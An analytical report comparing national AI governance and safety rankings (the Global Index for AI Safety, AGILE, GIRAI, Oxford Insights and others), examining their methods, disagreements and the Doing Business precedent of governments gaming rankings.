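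CAIDP urges Canada to pass an AI law, ratify the treaty and make oversight independent, all of which would strengthen protection. But Canada is already in the top tier without having done them, so the index gives it little reason to hurry. The United States has more room to rise, but its current government openly rejects the approach that CAIDP rewards. The index probably puts the most pressure on middle-tier countries that want to look like Canada or Norway.

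UNESCO's cooperative approach suits a government that wants to improve but doesn't know how. A ministry can admit to UNESCO that it has no qualified inspectors, which it would be unlikely to do if the answer lowered its place in a ranking. A government that uses AI to watch its opponents is unlikely to be as candid, and it can decline to take part. The countries with completed assessments are therefore a self-selected group, and their number is weak evidence of how the rest of the world is doing.

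An outside assessment can reduce its dependence on public documents by showing where they are missing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* cites the provision that supports each score, and records what evidence was missing and how it was searched for. Readers can then see whether a low score reflects a weak policy or a lack of documents. The method has so far covered only seven countries and the EU, and it too assesses written policy, not how it is carried out.

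Outsiders may be able to assess enforcement without much help from governments, because regulators often announce their investigations, fines and orders, as Canada's privacy commissioner did in the Clearview AI case. CAIDP's researchers already cite such cases in their account of Canada, but none of the twelve metrics counts them.

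## The Global Index for AI Safety: a ranking that includes existential risk

None of the indices described so far has a pillar on existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. In February 2025, a group of Chinese research institutes published an index of 40 countries that has one. *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2025) ranks the United States first with 76.0 points out of 100, the United Kingdom second with 74.6 and China third with 72.7. According to the index, none of the 40 governments has a plan for existential risk from AI.

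### The AGILE Index and its design principle

The safety index is an offshoot of the AGILE Index, a broader ranking of AI governance. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, leads the team behind both. The first AGILE Index came out in February 2024 and covered 14 countries with 39 indicators. Zeng, Lu and colleagues released it as a paper, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*, in 2025. The second edition, from July 2025, covers 40 countries with 43 indicators.

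The index starts from the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development", according to *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025). A country with a large AI industry needs more governance than one with hardly any, and its rules should mature as the technology does.

The scoring doesn't apply this principle, because a country's score is the plain average of four pillars: AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. A country gains points for building more AI, whether or not its governance keeps up. Suppose country A scores 90 on development and 50 on each of the other pillars, while country B scores 30 on development and 60 on each of the others. A gets 60 points overall and B gets 52.5, even though A's governance lags far behind its technology and B's is well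 ahead. Zeng and colleagues deal with such mismatches separately by sorting countries into types. They describe Ireland, Israel and New Zealand as "governance shortfallers", whose rules trail their AI development.

The fourth pillar has little to do with whether governance works. Its indicators include public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, and the number of popular open models and AI governance papers. A country could score well on all of these even if no rule had changed what companies do.

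China and the United States swapped places in the 2025 edition, putting China first. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American drop mainly to the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, and credit China with more stable policies. But something else must have contributed. Under their rules, a country with a comprehensive AI law in force gets 100 on the relevant indicator, and a country with only a draft gets 50. Falling from 100 to 50 would lower the overall US score by about 0.6 points, while the US lead in the first edition was at least 1.5 points, based on scores in *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*, which relays a China Daily report. The 2025 edition also added indicators for public trust in AI and people's expectations of it, and Chinese respondents are much more trusting than American ones.

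The 2025 edition also lists Norway among the countries enforcing the EU AI Act, which is still not in force there. Full marks for a comprehensive law are worth about 1.2 points.

### What the safety index counts

The Global Index for AI Safety uses the AGILE framework and covers the same number of countries. As of early December 2026, its only edition is dated 7 February 2025. A different Chinese institution produced a similarly named index in July 2026 that ranks the United States first and China second, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

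The safety index has six pillars:

| Pillar | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity, and AI incidents (more incidents mean a lower score) | A UN agency's cybersecurity index; the OECD's incident monitor |
| National institutions | Safety institutes, networks, laboratories and consortiums | Public information |
| Governance instruments | Laws, and technical or policy frameworks | Public information |
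| Research | Papers and patents on AI safety | A database of computer science papers; UN patent data |
| International participation | Ten declarations, commitments and meetings | Records of who took part |
| Existential safety preemption | Government planning and company grades | The index team's own assessment; the Future of Life Institute |

On the five levels of evidence, these are mostly stated policies, binding rules and implementation. No pillar counts inspections or fines.

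Recorded incidents rose from 366 in 2022 to 7,979 in 2024. The OECD's monitor works from news reports, so the rise partly reflects increased coverage of AI since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. A country with a free press may also look worse than one without, as with GIRAI's record of government misuse.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the laws on their list concern cybersecurity or information security, and that laws specifically on AI safety are scarce. The American entry is a 2015 bill on sharing information about cyber threats, the Chinese one is a 2016 cybersecurity law, and the South African one is a 2017 bill.

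Yet they leave out the EU AI Act, whose first bans took effect five days before the index came out. Germany gets credit for an IT security law instead. France and the Netherlands have no law on the list, while Italy, Spain and Ireland have neither a law nor a framework. This probably helps explain why Sweden, Finland and Denmark rank 31st, 34th and 37th. Five months later, the same team's AGILE Index treated the Act as a comprehensive AI law in every EU country it covered.

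The research pillar favours countries with many computer scientists. China accounts for 28.8% of the safety papers and the United States for 28.1%. Singapore has the highest share of safety research among its AI papers, at 9.1%. The researchers identified safety papers by keyword, and the topics range from aligning AI with human values to data privacy, so much of the count has no direct connection to catastrophic risk.

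### Where the top scores come from

The pillar scores appear only as bars in a chart, but the underlying records show why some countries do well:

| Country | Score | Safety bodies | Law / framework | Safety papers | Participation (of 10) | Company grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.0 | 2 | Both | 9,319 | 10 | D+, D-, F, F |
| United Kingdom | 74.6 | 2 | Both | 1,772 | 9 | D |
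| China | 72.7 | 1 | Both | 9,521 | 7 | F |
| South Korea | 70.3 | 1 | Both | 653 | 7 | None |
| Japan | 66.6 | 1 | Both | 604 | 6 | None |
| Germany | 49.4 | 0 | Both | 1,816 | 5 | None |

The index doesn't state how much weight each pillar has. If all six count equally, as the pillars of the AGILE Index do, each is worth up to 16.7 points. The scores of Japan and Germany fit this assumption. Japan leads by 17.2 points, slightly more than one full pillar, and the obvious difference between the two is that Japan has a safety institute. Germany has three times as many safety papers as Japan and took part in one fewer of the ten international activities.

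On the same assumption, full marks for institutions, instruments, research and participation would give the United States 66.7 of its 76 points. Its record suggests it is close to full marks on all four. Britain comes close too, with far fewer papers. China has the most papers, but its government took part in only two of the five intergovernmental activities. Its other five points for participation come from companies and scientists, who joined all five activities open to them.

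Countries can raise their scores on some of these pillars with little effort. Germany would climb from 9th place to about 6th by opening a safety institute, and the published method does not require the institute to have a minimum budget or test any models.

### An existential safety pillar with no government plans in it

The last pillar is meant to show how well governments and companies are preparing for existential risk. Its formula is simple:

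pillar score = 0.6 × government planning + 0.4 × company grade

Zeng and colleagues recorded government planning as absent in all 40 countries. They don't say what a government would have to do to earn points, so it is hard to tell how close any country came. In Britain, for example, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee on 24 February 2025 that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this. But he set out no plan for what the government would do if such a model appeared.

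Every country loses the same number of points for its lack of government planning (10 if the pillars count equally), so this doesn't affect the ranking. All the variation in the pillar comes from the company grades.

These grades come from the 2024 edition of an index by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and rate companies' strategies for existential safety. Six companies in three countries received grades. Anthropic got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and OpenAI a D-, while Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI each got an F.

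On the usual American scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3 and an F is worth 0, a D+ is worth 1.3, or about 30% of the maximum. Anthropic's grade adds about 2 points to the United States' total if the country is judged by its best company, but the total rises by only about 0.8 if it is judged by the average of its four companies. DeepMind's D adds about 1.6 points to Britain's total, which is most of the country's 1.9-point lead over China.

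That lead depends on treating DeepMind as British. The company is based in London but belongs to Google's American parent. Yet in the participation pillar, the index gives Britain no credit for safety commitments that Google signed in 2024. If DeepMind counted as American throughout, Britain and China would be nearly level. Newer grades would change little, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still gives no company more than a D+ for existential safety.

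On this pillar, a country with no advanced AI company scores zero, the same as a country whose company received an F. Peru, which builds no advanced AI systems, therefore scores no higher than China and lower than the United States. A government that stopped its companies from building a dangerous system would gain no points, and might lose the few its companies had earned.

The countries building the most powerful AI lead the index because the other five pillars mostly reward things that come with a large AI sector, such as researchers, institutes, technical standards and invitations to international meetings. Only the incident count clearly lowers their scores, and it makes up half of one pillar. The index also doesn't set a higher bar for countries that build more dangerous systems. Singapore and the United States earn credit for a safety institute on the same terms, although American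 companies build most of the leading models. Under the index's own design principle, the American institute should have to do much more to earn that credit.

### Argentina's police unit as a safety institution

The index lists nine countries as having a national AI safety institution. One is Argentina, for its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security (UIAAS, from its Spanish initials). Zeng and colleagues present the unit as an example of the different ways countries are building institutions for AI safety research.

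Argentina's security ministry created the unit in July 2024 to fight crime. The Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024) defines its mission as preventing, detecting, investigating and prosecuting crime by using AI. The head of the ministry's cybercrime department runs it, with staff from the federal police and security forces. Its functions include:

- patrolling social media, websites and the dark web;
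- identifying wanted people on live security cameras with facial recognition;
- predicting future crimes from historical data;
- building profiles of suspects;
- watching areas from drones;
- anticipating disturbances from activity on social media.

The unit also looks for cyberattacks and can use robots to defuse explosives. None of its eleven functions involves testing AI models, researching their risks or setting standards for them. The resolution says creating the unit involves no spending.

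The mistake may have started with the unit's name. The Spanish word *seguridad* can mean either safety or security, and the full name translates as "Unit for Artificial Intelligence Applied to Security". The index's reference links to a government announcement about new tools for fighting cybercrime, which should have made clear that the word meant security here.

The unit appears to account for a large part of Argentina's score. Argentina took part in none of the ten international activities and has no listed law or framework and no graded company. The same is true of Denmark and Peru, but they have no safety institution and score 19.1 and 15.8. Argentina scores 27.9 and ranks 13th, ahead of Italy, India and Switzerland. Without the unit, it would probably be near the bottom of the table.

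Human rights campaigners regard the unit as a danger. JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina's expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control* reports that the security ministry spent at least $1.2 million on surveillance technology in 2024 and 2025. Argentina also bought a licence for Clearview AI's facial recognition software in October 2025. Amnesty fears that the government could watch protesters, journalists and migrants. The ministry maintains that the federal police use facial recognition only in active judicial investigations, and no evidence has emerged that they used Clearview to identify protesters. But the resolution sets no limit on how long the unit can keep data and provides for no independent oversight. Some of the unit's powers resemble the misuse that GIRAI penalises more than the work of a safety institute.

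### Renamed institutes in Britain and the United States

The British and American institutes were set up to study the risks of advanced AI, so they are much better examples of what the pillar is meant to measure. Both have changed a lot since the index came out.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, a week after the index's release. The institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team working on criminal misuse. Kyle said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Narrowing the remit hardly weakened it on catastrophic risk.

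The American institute, founded to assess the risks of American AI, has changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced. The department told the center to evaluate AI systems for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also gave the center the new job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

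The web address that the index cites for the institute now leads to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as the institute is now called. The index also counts a consortium attached to the institute. That consortium also dropped "Safety" from its name in May 2026 and now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

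ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director was appointed in April and lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politics could influence the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

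The renamed center still has a role in testing models before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. It also leads a government taskforce on AI and national security, which had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to a note in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

A score based on whether an institute exists would probably stay the same despite these changes. Britain and the United States would lose points if the index required the word "safety" in the name, but it already accepts Singapore's Digital Trust Centre and the Argentine unit. Each country also has a second body on the list, so either might keep full marks even after closing its main institute.

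Such a score would also miss changes in the British institute's access to models and in its funding. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the most advanced models. In October 2026 the institute resumed testing them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. An institute without access to the leading models can do little of its main job, but Britain's score would have been the same before and after testing resumed. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government then promised the institute another £120 million, which would not affect the score either.

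In October the British government also promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. The index's published method is more likely to capture this plan, but scorers for a new edition would have to decide whether it counts as government planning for existential risk. If it received a quarter of the available marks, Britain would gain 2.5 points, more than the 1.4 that separate it from the United States.

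### The publishers' ties to China

The institutions behind the safety index have close links to China, one of the three countries at the top. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body. A national science and technology programme and Beijing's municipal science commission funded both the safety index and the AGILE Index. Zeng sits on two Chinese national committees, one on AI governance and one on AI ethics. He is also dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and co-chairs the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, whose assessment of 24 countries appeared earlier. He also has international roles, including membership of a UN advisory body on AI.

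The results don't obviously favour China. The safety index ranks China behind the United States and Britain, records no planning for existential risk by its government, and uses the F that an American organisation gave the only Chinese company graded. The Chinese government leads none of the ten activities in the participation pillar, and China loses points for not taking part in three of them.

Some of the choices help China, though. Three of the ten activities are meetings in one series of dialogues between scientists, held in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and China gets credit for all three. China's record of seven out of ten equals those of France and South Korea, but without the dialogues it would have four out of seven, while the other two would have seven out of seven. Counting the dialogues is reasonable, since scientists can sometimes keep talking when governments don't, but counting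 each meeting separately gives the series a lot of weight. The AGILE Index raises more serious doubts, because its state-funded team ranks its own country first and attributes the result partly to the stability of that country's policies.

Zeng writes in his foreword that the safety index is meant to help countries recognise their own deficiencies and learn from one another, not to sort them into "either paragons or laggards". That is a sensible aim, since every government fails the existential safety test. But the report ranks the 40 countries, with scores to one decimal place, and its first finding is that developed countries are generally better prepared. It places Argentina 13th and lists the country's police unit alongside the British and American safety institutes, which may not help an Argentine official see what the country lacks.

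## How far the indices agree about the same countries

Norway ranks first in GIRAI and 10th in the Oxford Insights index, but 28th of the 40 countries in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. The economist Levy Yeyati compared seven indices in 2025 and found that they often disagree about which countries lead.

Three of the seven are well-known rankings of AI capacity or preparedness:

- Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool covers 36 countries. Its 42 indicators include journal papers, private investment and AI laws, and a panel of experts sets the weights, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024).
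- The Tortoise Global AI Index covers 83 countries, with 122 indicators of implementation, innovation and investment, according to the data site Voronoi.
- The IMF AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries and has four equally weighted pillars: digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Mandon (2025), in *Beyond the AI Divide*, notes that it concerns readiness to adopt AI, not leadership in inventing it.

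The other four are GIRAI, the Oxford Insights index, the AGILE Index and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, which covers digital technology in general.

### Correlations between seven indices

Levy Yeyati calculated the correlation between the published scores of each pair of indices, using the countries that both cover. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, zero means no linear relationship, and a negative figure means that countries that score high in one index tend to score low in the other.

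The last column of the table gives the chance that two indices put two randomly chosen countries in the same order. It is calculated from the correlation between the indices as ½ + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Pair of indices | Correlation | Chance of agreeing on which country is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 | 88% |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 84% |
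| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 | 76% |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 | 67% |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 60% |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 | 52% |
| GIRAI and Stanford | −0.44 | 35% |

The average was 0.33 for all seven indices and 0.47 for the five other than AGILE and GIRAI. The eleven pairs that include AGILE or GIRAI must therefore average only about 0.2.

A correlation of 0.4 is weak for two indices that people use interchangeably. It means that one index accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other (0.4 squared). The two would agree about which of two countries is ahead 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Levy Yeyati writes the averages as percentages, but "47%" doesn't mean that the indices agree about 47% of countries.

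He also measured the gap between each country's best and worst rank. It was 4 places for the United States, 12 for the United Kingdom, 30 for Estonia, 31 for China and 61 for India.

### How much depends on the sample and the year

Part of that spread arises because the indices rank different numbers of countries. Estonia ranks 32nd in both the Tortoise and the Stanford index, which puts it in the top half of Tortoise's 83 countries but near the bottom of Stanford's 36. India ranks 4th in the Stanford index and 65th in the IMF's, but the lowest possible rank in Stanford's is 36th.

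Correlations also depend on which countries are in the sample. The Nation Thailand's *Thailand beats global AI average but governance gaps remain* gives the 2026 GIRAI scores of nine Southeast Asian countries. Their correlation with the latest Oxford Insights scores is 0.97, mostly because both indices put Singapore far ahead and Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar far behind. The two indices hardly agree about the five countries in between (Viet Nam, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines), where the correlation is about −0.2.

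The correlation of 0.93 between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices is high partly because the sample runs from the richest countries to the poorest. Any comparison with Stanford's index covers at most 36 countries, most of them with sizeable AI sectors, so a lower correlation is to be expected.

The years differ too. Levy Yeyati used the 2024 edition of GIRAI, the 2025 edition of AGILE and an Oxford Insights edition from before Oxford Insights changed its question. The United States ranked 5th in the 2024 GIRAI and ranks 27th in the current edition. With the newer rank, its spread across the seven indices grows from 4 places to 26, so the country whose ranks seemed to vary least now has almost as wide a spread as Estonia.

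His finding that GIRAI barely correlates with the other indices needs checking for a different reason. The appendix to his paper compares parts of the indices, and on these GIRAI agrees with the others rather well. Its scores for government frameworks correlate at 0.76 with Oxford Insights' governance scores and 0.73 with the IMF's. Its scores for national capacities correlate at 0.82 with Oxford Insights' infrastructure scores. It would be odd for the parts to match this closely and the totals hardly at all. The samples may differ, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Until someone repeats the calculation, the −0.44 correlation with Stanford's scores is weak evidence that countries with more responsible governance tend to have weaker AI sectors.

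### Five countries in three rankings

The table uses the latest edition of each ranking. The Saudi rank in GIRAI comes from a Forbes list that the Egyptian news site Elbalad reproduced.

| Country | GIRAI 2026 (of 135) | Oxford Insights 2025 (of 195) | AI safety index 2025 (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Kyrgyzstan | Reportedly 2nd in Asia | 119 | Not covered |
| United States | 27 | 1 | 1 |
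| China | 42 | 8 | 3 |
| Saudi Arabia | 67 | 15 | 11 |

Small gaps in such a table mean nothing, and only much larger ones need explaining. India ranked 21st in Eurasia Magazine's *Uzbekistan improves its ranking in global government AI readiness index* (2026) but fell to 27th when Oxford Insights corrected its 2025 scores. The same correction moved Kyrgyzstan from 116th, its rank in AKIpress' *Kyrgyzstan ranks 116th in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2026), to 119th.

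Norway ranks low in the *Global Index for AI Safety* because the index lists no Norwegian safety institute, law or technical framework, and no Norwegian company has a grade for existential safety. Norway gets credit for only one of the ten international activities, a 2023 statement on AI risk. Most of its 22.8 points therefore probably come from the pillar on cybersecurity and AI incidents. If the six pillars count equally, a safety institute alone could lift Norway from 28th to 13th. GIRAI has no indicator for a national safety institute as such, and it gives Norway credit for policies on topics that the safety index does not cover.

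For Kyrgyzstan, the indices differ mainly in how much weight they give to policy. Kyrgyzstan ranks second in Asia in GIRAI, so it must score higher than at least one of China and Singapore, which both have about 45 points. Even if its background conditions were as good as China's and its civil society score equalled Ukraine's, the highest in the world, it would need a policy score of about 40, compared with an average of about 28. Civil society can't be the main reason for its high rank, because that pillar is worth at most 10 points. Civil society did matter most in the 2024 edition, where Kyrgyzstan had 7.4 points, which the Georgian organisation IDFI attributed largely to the country's non-governmental sector.

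Oxford Insights gives Kyrgyzstan 16 for policy capacity, 31 for governance, 44 for AI infrastructure and 22 for development and diffusion. 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan ranks 119th in AI Readiness Index, lagging behind neighbors* gives the total as 33.28. Policy capacity and governance together make up a quarter of the score. Even with 100 on both, Kyrgyzstan would only reach 69th place, because it lacks the computing power, skills and AI companies that make up half of the score. GIRAI gives policy 60% of the weight and does not count processors.

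The United States is the reverse case. It has the world's highest Oxford Insights scores for AI infrastructure (92) and for development and diffusion (88), but GIRAI gives no points for either. China also does better on measures that reward size. It has the second-highest infrastructure score, and the safety index credits it with more safety papers than any other country.

Saudi Arabia ranks high in both indices for largely unrelated reasons. In the Oxford Insights index, it scores above 88 on policy capacity, governance and public sector adoption. In the safety index, it is one of nine countries recorded as having both a law and a framework. The law is on cybercrime, and the framework is a simplified security and compliance assessment for AI models. If the index's indicators were weighted equally, the law and framework would account for most of Saudi Arabia's 21-point lead over Norway.

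GIRAI's penalty for misuse explains little of Saudi Arabia's rank of 67th. Thailand ranks 60th with 37 points, so Saudi Arabia has at most 37, and removing its 4% penalty would add at most about 1.5 points.

### Different questions or poor measurement

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because AI capacity and responsible governance are different things. The United States' lead in computing power, for example, should not affect its GIRAI score.

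Indices also disagree when they measure the same thing. Levy Yeyati compared scores for innovation and research from six of the seven indices and found an average correlation of 0.58. A correlation of that size means that one index's score accounts for about a third of the variation in another's. The lowest correlation, 0.02, was between Stanford's score for research and development and the IMF's for innovation and economic integration.

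This is good evidence that the indices measure innovation inconsistently, but it overstates the problem, because the six scores measure somewhat different things under similar names. Mandon points out that the IMF's pillar includes openness to trade, while one of Stanford's indicators is total private investment in AI, which favours large economies. A small, open economy could score well with the IMF and badly with Stanford, and both scores could be correct.

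The indices agree much more on infrastructure. Infrastructure scores from Oxford Insights, the IMF and the OECD have correlations between 0.82 and 0.92. Internet access is easier to define than innovation, and statistical agencies have measured it for years. But indices that use the same statistics also share any errors in them, so a high correlation doesn't prove that a score is right.

The 0.93 correlation between Oxford Insights and the IMF is open to a similar doubt. In the editions that Levy Yeyati compared, Oxford Insights covered governments' use of AI in public services, while the IMF covered how whole economies adapt to AI. Scores on such different subjects should probably not match so closely, so both indices may largely be measuring how developed a country is. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per person and whether a country is in Latin America and the Caribbean explain 39%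 of the variation in Oxford Insights' scores and 43% in the IMF's, but only 3% in Stanford's.

Agreement on governance matters most to anyone who reads these rankings as evidence of good conduct. The governance scores from GIRAI, Oxford Insights and the IMF agree fairly well, with correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.85. But AGILE's score for governance environment has almost no correlation with Oxford Insights' governance score (0.02), a weak negative correlation with the IMF's (−0.15) and a stronger negative one with GIRAI's (−0.32). It also correlates negatively with AGILE's own score for governance instruments (−0.34), so averaging the two partly cancels out the information in each.

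Two indices can rate individual countries very differently even when their overall correlation is high. Oxford Insights' governance pillar has a purpose close to GIRAI's, yet Saudi Arabia is sixth in the world on that pillar and in the middle of GIRAI's table. Different weights can't fully explain this, because the Oxford Insights figure is for governance alone. Kyrgyzstan has the opposite mismatch. Oxford Insights gives it a governance score of 31, while GIRAI apparently gives it one of the better policy scores in Asia. For both countries, at least one of the two indices is probably a poor measure of how well the government protects people from harm by AI.

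### What a choice of rankings is worth

A government that can choose which ranking to cite will look better than one judged by a single ranking, and this advantage grows the more the rankings disagree. Suppose a country is exactly average and seven indices each score it with some error. Its best score will typically be good enough for about 18th place out of 135 if every pair of indices correlates at 0.33, but only about 49th if every pair correlates at 0.93. Both figures assume that scores follow a bell curve.

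Saudi Arabia can cite many different ranks. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks third globally in AI model development* cites its 15th place in the Oxford Insights index and its 19th in Stanford's. Economy Middle East reported its 11th place in the safety index. Pillars and single indicators provide still more ranks. Al Amir, in *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th globally in AI growth, first in Arab world*, reports its place for growth in the Global AI Index without giving its overall rank. Each of these ranks can be accurate, but none of them measures what GIRAI measures, and GIRAI ranks the country 67th.

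Critics can also choose the index that suits them. An opponent of the Norwegian government could cite the country's 28th place for AI safety and leave out that it ranks first in GIRAI. Because the indices disagree, any government can often answer a bad result by citing another index that contradicts it.

Levy Yeyati worries that governments will "invest for the index", and proposes a tool without a league table. Every country would be assessed on the same foundations, such as infrastructure and institutions, and would then choose extra modules to suit its priorities. Levy Yeyati's March 2026 technical note with the Inter-American Development Bank calls this a scorecard and outlines a pilot in Latin America and the Caribbean. A government would have no rank to advertise, but it would still help choose what it is measured on. A government with a poor record on rights could pick the module on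 innovation.

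## The World Bank's Doing Business index: how governments responded to a ranking and how it was manipulated

Levy Yeyati's worry that governments will "invest for the index" has a well-documented precedent in the World Bank's Doing Business report. Published yearly from 2003 to 2019, the report assessed how easy each country's rules made it to run a company. More than fifty governments had committees that used its data to plan reforms. The Bank ended the report in 2021 after finding that its own staff had improperly altered the data for four countries.

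### What Doing Business scored

The final edition ranked 190 economies on 41 indicators covering ten topics, such as starting a business, paying taxes and getting a construction permit. The Bank mostly asked lawyers, judges and notaries what the law required, according to LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015). It used standard cases to make the answers comparable. For construction permits, the case was a warehouse, and the rank depended on how many procedures and days and how much money it took to comply with every formality.

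With few exceptions, a country scored better whenever a step became quicker or cheaper. The index measured the burden a rule placed on a company, not its benefit to workers or neighbours. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected to this, and the Bank eventually removed the labour indicators from the ranking.

The Bank chose to rank countries because, as a 2005 staff paper put it, "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) compared online media coverage of eight such indices between 2010 and 2017 and found that Doing Business received 65% of the mentions.

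### Four ways to raise a score

A government that wanted a better score for construction permits had four options:

1. Real reform: it could merge offices and hire staff, so that builders actually waited less.
2. Reform aimed only at what is scored: it could shorten the procedure in the law, or speed up permits for warehouses alone, and leave other builders waiting.
3. Selective supply of information: it could tell the Bank about every improvement and no new delay, or influence the local experts who filled in the questionnaires.
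4. Pressure on the publisher: it could complain to the Bank's leaders until someone changed the figures or the method.

All four can raise a country's rank by the same amount, but only real reform makes it easier for companies in general to do business. Lobbying is hard to police because some of it is legitimate. A government is entitled to send evidence and protest if its score contains a mistake.

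### Evidence that the ranking changed policy

The Bank had no explicit mandate over business regulation, as Knowledge at Wharton points out in an interview with the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons. They argue that a ranking changes what investors, voters and other governments know about a country, and that officials act because they expect those groups to judge them. A low score on one topic can embarrass the ministry responsible. A leader who already wants reform can use a bad rank against officials who profit from red tape.

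Politicians talked as if the rank mattered. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said he wanted the country in the top ten by 2010. Indonesia aimed for the top 40, Morocco for the top 50 and Russia for the top 20, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. Doshi and colleagues found 51 English-language news stories from 2016, covering 26 countries, that cited senior officials on the index. Officials in half of them had publicly committed to a target rank.

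In 2002 only 13% of countries required fewer than six procedures to start a business, and by 2014 half did. But many governments were deregulating anyway, so Doshi and colleagues tested whether requirements fell faster after 2006, when the Bank first published a full ranking. They compared the procedures, days, cost and minimum capital needed to start a business in 134 countries.

All four measures fell faster after 2006 in a simple model. Once the model allowed for a steady downward trend, only procedures and cost still showed a break. The initial effects were small, about 2% fewer procedures and 5% lower costs, and neither was quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This is weak evidence on its own, but the test was a hard one because some governments had probably started responding before the full ranking appeared. The Bank had been publishing data since 2002 and a list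 of the best and worst performers since 2005.

Between 2007 and 2014, countries with a reform committee made 2.7 reforms a year on average, while the rest made 1.2. Countries with committees climbed 11 places in the ranking, and the others fell 13. Countries with committees also gained more from each reform, about 1.03 places compared with 0.55 for the others.

Doshi and colleagues conclude that the committees chose reforms to improve their country's rank. That seems likely, though nobody recorded when the committees were formed, and governments already eager to reform may have been more likely to set one up. The figures also can't show whether the extra places per reform came from better reforms or from a closer match to the scoring rules.

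Investors appear to notice a bad rank. In an experiment, Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the growth, inflation, unemployment and income per person of an unnamed emerging economy. One group saw only these figures, a second also learned that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, and a third learned that it ranked 130th. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to recommend investing there, from 1 to 7.

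| Comparison | Difference in rating |
|---|---|
| Ranked 30th rather than 130th | 1.13 points higher |
| No rank rather than 130th | 0.98 points higher |
| Ranked 30th rather than no rank | 0.15 points higher (not significant) |

A bad rank put investors off, but a good one had little effect. After adjusting for respondents' industry, experience and similar factors, the penalty for a bad rank relative to no rank shrinks to about 0.6 points and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Real investors also have far more to go on than five facts. Doshi and colleagues stress that the experiment doesn't show that a better rank brings in money, though it does make politicians' fear of a low rank easier to understand.

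The unnamed country was based on India, where Narendra Modi had made the ranking a campaign issue. As prime minister, he promised to raise India from 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. His government published 46 policy proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly, and adopted many of them, including a cut in business registration time from 27 days to one. It also ranked India's states on a 98-point plan. Officials lobbied the Doing Business team directly, listing their measures and asking for a better score.

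India climbed thirty places in the 2018 edition and entered the top hundred for the first time. Modi's main opponent, Rahul Gandhi, said the government should ask Indians whether doing business had become easier.

### What companies said when someone asked them

The World Bank already asked company managers about their own experience, including how long they waited for permits, in its Enterprise Surveys. *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared the managers' answers with Doing Business figures for operating permits, construction permits and imports in over 100 countries.

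Most companies reported much shorter times than the law implied. The median Doing Business figure for a construction permit was 210 days, while companies reported 59 on average. Reported times also varied widely within countries. In Ecuador, where Doing Business gave 65 days for starting a business, the fastest tenth of companies reported getting an operating licence in a day or less, and the slowest tenth reported 60 days or more.

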